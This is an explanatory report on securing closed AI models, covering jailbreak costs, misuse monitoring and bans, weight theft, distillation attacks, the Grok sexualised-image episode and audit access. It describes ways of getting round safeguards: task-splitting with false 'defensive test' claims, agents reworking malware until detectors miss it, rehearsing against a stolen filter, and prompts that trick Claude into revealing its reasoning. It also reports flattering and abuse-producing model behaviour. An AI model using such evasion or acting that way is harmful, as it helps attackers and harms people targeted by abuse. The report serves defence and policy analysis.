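In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking models instead of the hours required. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. But a high cost doesn't make a model safe, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6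 Sol help with cyberattacks.

Seven hours or $14,000 would not stop a government and may not stop a well-funded criminal group, but it could deter many people acting alone. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Jailbreaking can also make a model less useful. Anthropic found that some methods reduced a model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to as little as 32%. But AISI's best attacks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

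An attacker with an ordinary account also has to go unnoticed for all those hours. In one demonstration described by The Star, AISI's team sent thousands of automated prompts before the system complied. A provider that counts failed attempts would have plenty of warning, but one that looks only at whether each request gets through could miss the attack.

### Patterns, people and bans

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which, by its assessment, Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent and claimed to be doing defensive tests. A filter that checks one exchange at a time could easily let each task through.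 The account's overall activity was much more unusual, with thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

To find such patterns, a provider must keep records of what its customers do. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect abuse spread over several requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. This retention is a drawback for a law firm or a hospital with confidential data. The Cyber Verification Program generally requires it too, although some organisations are exempt.

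People then have to decide which of the flagged accounts are abusive, and even an excellent filter can give them many false alarms. Suppose ten requests in a million are seriously harmful and a filter catches all ten. If it also flags 0.05% of harmless requests, it produces about 500 false alarms, so only one flag in 51 is correct. At the older rate of 0.38%, about one flag in 380 would be correct. A provider that banned people after a single flag would mostly ban innocent customers. Reviewers can make fewer mistakes by looking at the rest of the account's activity, but this takes time.

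The investigation into the 2025 espionage case took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. By then the hackers had broken into a small number of their targets.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes more cases in which the company stopped an operation only after serious harm. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had software agents check whether security products could detect its malicious programs, and rebuild the programs until the products no longer detected them. Monitoring allowed Anthropic to reconstruct much of this, including how the group chose its targets. But the group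 had already taken email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

Another set of cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also stole customers' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its real owner, so identity checks don't help, and suspending the account also locks out the victim.

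These attacks were much faster than the enforcement. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. In another breach, the attackers used a single stolen credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban ten days or three weeks later is too late to help the first victim, though it can still protect others.

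The report covers only misuse that Anthropic found, and the company selected the most notable cases, so it doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. Anthropic found no misuse of the Fable or Mythos models except one attempt to copy a model's abilities through its outputs. Their stronger filters may be the reason, but Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three months of the period, and attackers who were getting what they needed from older models had little reason to switch.

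Even so, the monitoring allowed Anthropic to end the activity on its own service, warn others and use what it had learned to improve its safeguards. This would have been impossible with a downloaded model.

### Patching and withdrawing a model

Patching a weakness closes it for every user, not just the one a ban would remove. The provider must first learn of the weakness through its own monitoring or from outsiders such as AISI, and a hurried patch can block harmless requests. After the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026 over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic brought it back with a new filter. Government testers considered the model's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

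If a patch isn't enough, the provider can restore an earlier version or withdraw the model. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made the model flatter users. Because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, users did not have to install anything or even know about the problem. But OpenAI acted only after the update had reached the public, and it could not undo the conversations people had already had.

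If OpenAI had found the same fault in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it could have published a corrected version and a warning, but everyone with a copy would have had to decide whether to replace it. Some would never have heard of the problem, and a few might have preferred the faulty version.

A provider can restore an earlier version only if it has kept that version in working order. Withdrawing a model altogether affects every customer who depends on it, so the provider should decide in advance what would justify a withdrawal and who can order one at short notice.

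### Signs that enforcement is failing

Banned users returning under new names are one sign that enforcement is failing. A provider can look for them by comparing new accounts with banned ones, for example by payment details, devices and patterns of use. A low count may only mean that the provider is bad at recognising them. The provider can learn more by having testers return after a ban and measuring how long they keep access before they are banned again.

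Detection can also come too late, and the average time between a flag and a ban doesn't include that delay. Providers should measure response time from the first harmful request, which investigators can often find in the records afterwards. A two-day delay might be acceptable for a spammer who needs weeks to do much damage, but it is far too long for a data thief who needs three hours. For fast-moving harms, the provider could suspend an account automatically and have a person review it afterwards, as long as innocent customers can regain access quickly.

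Providers can easily miss a rise in false refusals, because many people who receive one rephrase the request or go to another company instead of complaining. After every change, a provider can measure false refusals by testing its filters on a fixed set of harmless requests, including the kinds that nurses, security staff and biology students make. It should test a set of forbidden requests at the same time, since the easiest way to reduce false refusals is to let more of everything through.

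## Keeping code, weights and abilities from leaking out

Enforcement of this kind works only while nobody else has a copy of the model. A developer can't disable stolen weights the way an owner can disable a stolen password by changing it. Even if the developer later trains a better model, the thief and anyone the thief gives the old one to can still run it.

Stealing a model's weights is also far cheaper than training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone who already had a model's weights could produce about 750 words of output for less than half a cent. Both models are now old, but the difference is so large that newer prices would hardly change the conclusion.

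### Controls that depend on secrecy

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know a cipher's design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is slow, while a key is short and easy to replace.

A developer can apply this test to its ethical controls by imagining that its worst customers have read all its source code and internal rules. A list of forbidden words would fail, since customers could avoid those words. So would a secret rule that closes an account at its third flag, because a customer who knew the rule could stop after two and open another account. Identity checks, bans and the power to withdraw a model would mostly pass, because they depend on who controls the servers and login keys. A developer can replace a login key in minutes.

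Filters are harder to judge. A good filter would still block most harmful requests after an attacker had read its code. But many filters are themselves models, and an attacker with a working copy of one, including its weights, could practise against it in private. In the earlier invented example, an ordinary user had about a 14% chance of succeeding before a ban. An attacker with a copy of the filter could send only the wordings it passes, and would almost certainly succeed without being flagged. The filter's weights therefore need nearly as much protection as the model's, although the developer can retrain a filter after a leak.

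A model's weights fit Kerckhoffs's principle badly. They have to stay secret, like a cryptographic key, but replacing them doesn't make a stolen copy useless.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for different attackers. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attackers a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the requirements of the ones below it.

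| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, logins with more than one step |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with a record of all sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
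| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers |

A company at SL2 may guard its servers well and still be unprepared for a disgruntled employee, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, better encryption doesn't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to decrypt the files.

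Keeping fewer copies is probably the simplest protection, since a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. The speaker expects companies to move them into data centres. Weights on a laptop would not meet even SL2.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. A company can ease the conflict with software that lets researchers run experiments on a model without reading or copying its weights. This software also helps protect the weights from an outsider who has taken over an employee's computer.

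Limiting the rate of outgoing data makes weights slower to steal because the files are so large. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes over a fast data-centre connection of 1.25 gigabytes per second. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, copying would take more than 11 days, and the security team would have a fair chance of noticing. The connection could still carry replies to many customers at once, since one megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of plain text. But a service with millions of users would need many such connections, and images take up far more data than text. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and to severely harm legitimate use.

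Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and as they move between machines, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. "Confidential computing" decrypts the weights only inside protected hardware, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for everyday use.

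RAND concluded at the time that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but that doesn't mean any company meets it.

The speaker in *Security* gives a personal estimate of which security level the leading companies meet, but notes that this information isn't publicly stated anywhere. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, though, a company with sound security should be able to name its level without making theft much easier. Until companies do so, customers have little information about how safe the weights are.

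### Leaks and break-ins so far

The best-known leak of weights came from people who had received them legitimately. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and someone soon posted a copy online. Meta's main control over who used LLaMA was its choice of recipients, and that one public copy ended it. RAND describes the leak as irreversible and LLaMA as one of the most capable models of its time. It also mentions a more debatable case involving a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

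A leak of source code is often less serious than a leak of weights. In 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reportedly leaked. The tool runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so its code doesn't contain the model's weights. Someone who read the code could learn how the tool instructs the model, and perhaps how to get around checks that run on their own machine, but Anthropic's server-side filters, logs and bans would keep working.

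Training code and research methods are more valuable to a rival, who could use them to build a similar model without the same ethical controls. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to this kind of know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A thief can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which limits on outgoing data do little to prevent.

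An insider case at OpenAI may have involved know-how of this kind. On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the allegation is true, the device could have recorded plans and technical discussions, but it would not by itself have disabled the company's filters or bans.

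The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

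The intrusion apparently left Anthropic's ethical controls in place. But customer details could help a criminal pose as Anthropic and trick a vetted customer into giving up a login. The private forum members who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly used a contractor's credentials, so using someone else's login is a realistic way around vetting.

Nobody has reported a loss of weights in these 2026 incidents, but this is weak evidence that all the leading models are safe. RAND notes that the most capable attackers usually stay in a system for years before being discovered. Many of its national security experts also said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, unlike whoever posted LLaMA online, who wanted people to have it.

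### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider can copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a rival can do the same to a closed model through an ordinary account.

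A distilled model isn't an exact copy of the original, and a rival still needs computing power to train it. In 2024, RAND included distillation in its list of attacks, but its experts were very unsure how feasible it was.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes some more elaborate versions. In one, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and could use the scores to train its own model. In another, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning that might have led to it. A model can learn more from worked reasoning than from answers alone, so Anthropic treats requests for such reasoning as a possible warning sign.

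### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The February figures come from its own post. The first Alibaba row comes from a letter to US senators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and the second comes from Anthropic's September report on misuse, as reported by the local news site WDEZ.

| Accused company | Date or period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
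|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three companies together |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

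The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The September report accused seven laboratories based in China in all.

The US government has made similar accusations. A White House memo in April blamed mostly China-based groups for "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets and dated the activity to at least late 2024. OpenAI separately accused Moonshot at the end of the month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

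The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters. The Chinese government responded in July, after White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new open-weight model, Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) called the US accusations unsupported by evidence and accused the US of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer that publishes a model may allow people to train on its output, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

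The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models had followed American ones very quickly. This argument has some force for Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, only about five weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5 was offline for part of that time. But distillers can move fast. By Anthropic's account, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

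Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers also objected that Kratsios had shown no evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic gave more detail in its February post, saying that account data led to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but how much it contributed to any particular model is much less clear.

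### How well detection works

A single prompt meant to collect training data, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, can look harmless. Anthropic looks for variations of such a prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Identical timing and shared payment methods can also show that the accounts are coordinated.

Per-account limits do little against someone with enough accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges in the letter about Alibaba come to roughly 1,150 per account, or 26 a day over 45 days, which a busy programmer could send. The later activity was much more concentrated, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be about 850 for each of 3,500 accounts. That should be easier to spot, although a legitimate business can send just as many.

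In an unusual success, Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before the company released the model it was training, but the campaign still produced over 13 million exchanges by the end. Banning accounts is a weak remedy because resellers quickly replace them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

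Uren (2026) explains in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that these resellers mainly serve ordinary people in China, including students, professors and programmers, who can't buy access to American models directly. Some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. To pass identity checks, they use false documents or recruit people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person.

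A laboratory that buys these records doesn't need an account, so the provider can't ban it. Anthropic says resellers often save conversations without their customers' knowledge. It also accuses some laboratories of secretly passing their own users' requests to Claude and keeping the exchanges for training. People who thought they were using one company's chatbot may therefore have had private questions sent to another.

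Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which distillers had exploited most often. It also shares warning signs with other companies and tries to make Claude's output less useful for training. Laboratories distilling Claude have responded with new prompts meant to trick it into revealing its reasoning. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that leading companies have had "mixed success" against misuse in general, since they also want their products to be easy to use. The companies can't rely on export controls either, because sending requests to a model doesn't count as exporting it, a former US official explained in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

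Vetted access appears to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

The increase in Anthropic's counts between February and September could mean that distillation grew, that detection improved, or both.

### What happens to the ethical limits

A distilled model doesn't come with the filters, logs and bans around the original. It may learn some refusals if its training examples include them, but whoever makes the copy can leave those examples out. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep the original safeguards, and that the danger grows if someone publishes their weights. This is plausible, but the February post includes no tests of the accused companies' models.

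A rival that copies a model can also use the original to train the copy to follow rules that the original's developer did not choose. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored subjects.

Kimi K3 provides some indirect evidence about safeguards. British and American government institutes tested its hacking abilities, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it helped develop and carry out attacks without objecting. This behavior would fit Anthropic's warning if Moonshot did distill Claude, but the tests don't show whether safeguards were lost in distillation or Moonshot never added any.

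Kimi K3 was considerably weaker at hacking than the leading American models, which the institutes tested with their external safeguards switched off. On a test based on 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the American models scored 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target for 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's public answers would contain few examples for another model to learn from. If so, a filter that stops a harmful answer from reaching a user also keeps it out of a rival's training data. But even the best independently trained open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so Kimi K3 might have scored lower anyway.

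Filters also can't withhold everything useful for an attack, because ordinary programming skills help with hacking too. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

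## Letting outsiders check a closed model

Holding the only copy of a model lets a developer enforce ethical rules, but it doesn't ensure that the rules are good or that the developer enforces them. In early 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI had full control over its chatbot Grok, and people still used it to make huge numbers of sexualised images of strangers.

### Grok and the sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia summarised in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Users could also ask Grok's public account on X, the social network xAI owned, to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. From late December, users flooded the account with requests to remove the clothes of real women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them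 sexually.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Their newspaper, the New York Times, used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

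The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither count shows how many of the people were real and had not consented.

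The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the center estimated a total of more than 23,000 on one website over 11 days. Because the estimate rests on so few images, the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 through sampling error alone. The center may also have misjudged some people's ages.

X at first blamed its users. In a statement on 3 January, it did not apologise for what Grok could do and warned users that they could lose their accounts for making illegal requests, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gave X four days to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the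 change "simply made that generation profitable".

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, as DW reported. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans.

X therefore took two weeks after Musk's post to block these requests for everyone. It probably spent most of that time deciding to act. According to Virginia's lawsuit, most major developers already designed their products to prevent such images, so xAI would not have had to invent a safeguard.

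The block also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's app and website kept making sexual images in private. The company ran those too and could have changed them, so a lack of control doesn't explain this gap.

Problems continued for months. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

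Closed access did help once the company acted, because a single change applied to every user of Grok's account on X, whereas people with their own copies of the model could have carried on. But a private copy isn't connected to a social network, so the owner of a popular closed service can also spread abuse faster. One of the largest forums for faked images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account produced millions of images in days, though still images aren't directly comparable to videos, because it was free, easy to use and built into X.

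### What the company disclosed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of the three annual risk reports X has produced under this law assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and called the controls on it adequate.

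X may have thought that its duty covered the social network and not the chatbot. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining a similar issue: whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before adding Grok's features. If companies can decide which products to leave out, a regulator can receive a report every year that omits the most dangerous one.

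Other details came out through journalists and courts. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had more than 80 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. Virginia's lawsuit quotes Grok's system instructions, which it could do because xAI had published them. The instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. Publishing them was useful, but the instructions alone don't show which filters were running or how well they worked.

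Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits in November 2026, and the courts have not yet ruled. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, described sexual content involving minors as "abhorrent". It said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

### What different kinds of access can establish

Outsiders could study the Grok images without the company's help because Grok's account posted them publicly. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out on 5 January, in the middle of the surge, and analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests. Outsiders could not analyse the images that people made privately in the app, so a fall in public images may overstate how much the abuse declined.

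For most closed models, an auditor needs the developer's cooperation to learn much more than an ordinary customer could. The table shows what each form of access adds.

| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: the right to send requests and read replies | That a failure happens, and how often it happens on the requests tried | Failures nobody thought to look for; whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter |
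| Internal workings: the weights, the values inside the model as it runs, and the ability to fine-tune it | Weaknesses that are hard to find with queries; abilities that refusal training hides | How people use the model, and why the developer built it that way |
| Documents and staff: code, training data, internal test results, and people who can explain them | What the developer knew, chose and neglected to check | Whether the model behaves as the documents say |

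Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can prove a failure exists by finding an example, but they can't prove that there are none.

A small test can easily miss a serious problem. In the center's sample of Grok's images, about one in 200 was a sexualised image of a child. Someone who checked 100 of Grok's images at random would have had about a 60% chance of seeing none. An auditor who checked 1,000 images and found nothing harmful could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in 1,000 were harmful. A total of 4.4 million images could still include up to about 13,000 harmful ones. This calculation is also valid only if the auditor's sample resembles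 what users ask for, which is unlikely if some users deliberately look for weaknesses.

Queries can also mislead when the developer knows the test questions, because it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

An auditor with access to a model's internal workings can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the result to search for a failure step by step. This is harder with text than with images because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but there are workarounds. The auditor can also alter values inside the model directly. If the model still behaves well, that is stronger evidence than good behaviour on a list of prompts.

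Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only compare the answers given to conservatives and liberals. With internal access, the auditor can test whether another program can predict a user's politics from the numerical values inside the model. If it can't, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and the program might fail only because it was looking for the wrong pattern.

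Fine-tuning lets an auditor find out what the model could do if a thief or a customer with fine-tuning access removed its refusals. Documents help the auditor trace a fault to its cause. For example, an internal test report from before launch can show whether the developer knew about a problem and released the model anyway.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It argues that auditors need at least query access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and work on any kind of model. They also carry fewer risks than deeper access. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, since query access can be necessary without being enough. The paper also claims that answers to queries faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only of the version the auditor tested. For example,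 an auditor who tested Grok's account on X after 14 January would have learned little about Grok's app.

How much access an audit needs depends on the claim it has to support. A few requests, without access to the weights, would have been enough to discover that Grok was undressing people. A developer that wants to assure the public that its model can't easily be made to do this has to give auditors much more access. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit state what access the auditors had. Otherwise a company could advertise a day of sending prompts as a full inspection, and people might trust the model more than they should.

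### Giving access without causing leaks

Developers object that deeper audits could expose trade secrets or leak a model that criminals could misuse. They also have less respectable reasons to refuse, since an audit may reveal poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond queries and limited documents. When lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

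They propose several ways to reduce the risk. In supervised access, the auditor sends an analysis program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results but not the weights. The auditor could first develop the program on a mock version of the model. Shevlane had suggested a similar arrangement for researchers who want to study how a private model works.

Keeping the weights on the server doesn't always protect them. An auditor could reconstruct them from the results of some calculations, while sharing a small part of the weights may be harmless. Developers therefore need a way to object to particular requests, but someone else has to decide whether each objection is fair, because a developer that could make the final decision could refuse any request that might embarrass it.

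Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and laws could also forbid auditors to disclose secrets or have conflicts of interest, as they already do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make the risk of leaks comparable to the risk from the developer's own staff, who may be more likely to take know-how to competitors because those companies try to hire them.

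That comparison is less reassuring for the most capable models. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and five auditors would add significantly to a group that small. Supervised access seems the better default for these models, with secure rooms for questions auditors can't answer that way.

### Protecting testers and testing before release

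Many useful checks come from people the developer did not invite. X has made this work harder. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over a study of hate speech on X, claiming that the group had collected data illegally. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform.

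A provider may also be unable to tell a tester from an abuser, because both send the same forbidden requests. SpaceX Super Intelligence has brought at least three lawsuits against users it accuses of making illegal sexual images with Grok. The lawsuits are reasonable if the accusations are true, but a researcher testing the safeguards could fear being sued too.

Legal protection for good-faith testers would remove much of that fear. A developer could promise not to sue or ban people who follow published rules, such as stopping once they have shown that a weakness exists and reporting it privately. Anthropic's dispute with the startup Cathedral over its break-in suggests that the rules would have to be clear. Testing whether a model will make sexual images of children would need authorisation in law, because making them is a crime whatever a company promises.

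Government testers are good candidates for such permission, and they can test a model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests the safeguards of leading models. But a test for help with hacking or biological weapons would not have found a fault in Grok's photo editor. A government that wants to prevent this kind of abuse has to test for ordinary cruelty as well as catastrophic harm.

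British and EU law already require some assessment before release. Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. But in both cases the company carries out the assessment itself, and the regulator might not look at it until something has gone wrong.

Ofcom has moved much more slowly than X. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site in the UK. It called its investigation of X a matter of the highest priority, yet nine months later it was only starting to decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's case was still open in early December. X made its main changes within days of Ofcom's first demand, so the threat of enforcement may have had more effect than the formal process so far.

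### Who should make the ethical decisions

Closed models concentrate ethical judgement about sex, politics, medicine and security in a few large developers. In the Grok case, one company decided what counted as good intent for tens of millions of people. A more careful company would have made a better decision, but its users would have had no more say in it.

Shevlane proposes letting governments or independent bodies set the terms of access. Alcohol sales offer a precedent, since governments don't let each shop decide whether to serve children. Shevlane also suggests a central service that would host models from many developers and have its own experts decide on access to each one. This would particularly help universities and small companies, which may be unable to run such controls themselves.

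Shevlane doubts that publishing the weights instead would do much for people with little power. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't give everybody the power to arrest people. Likewise, an employee can't start using AI surveillance on the boss, even if the software is free. The owner of a closed model can at least refuse to sell it to a government that wants to use it for repression.

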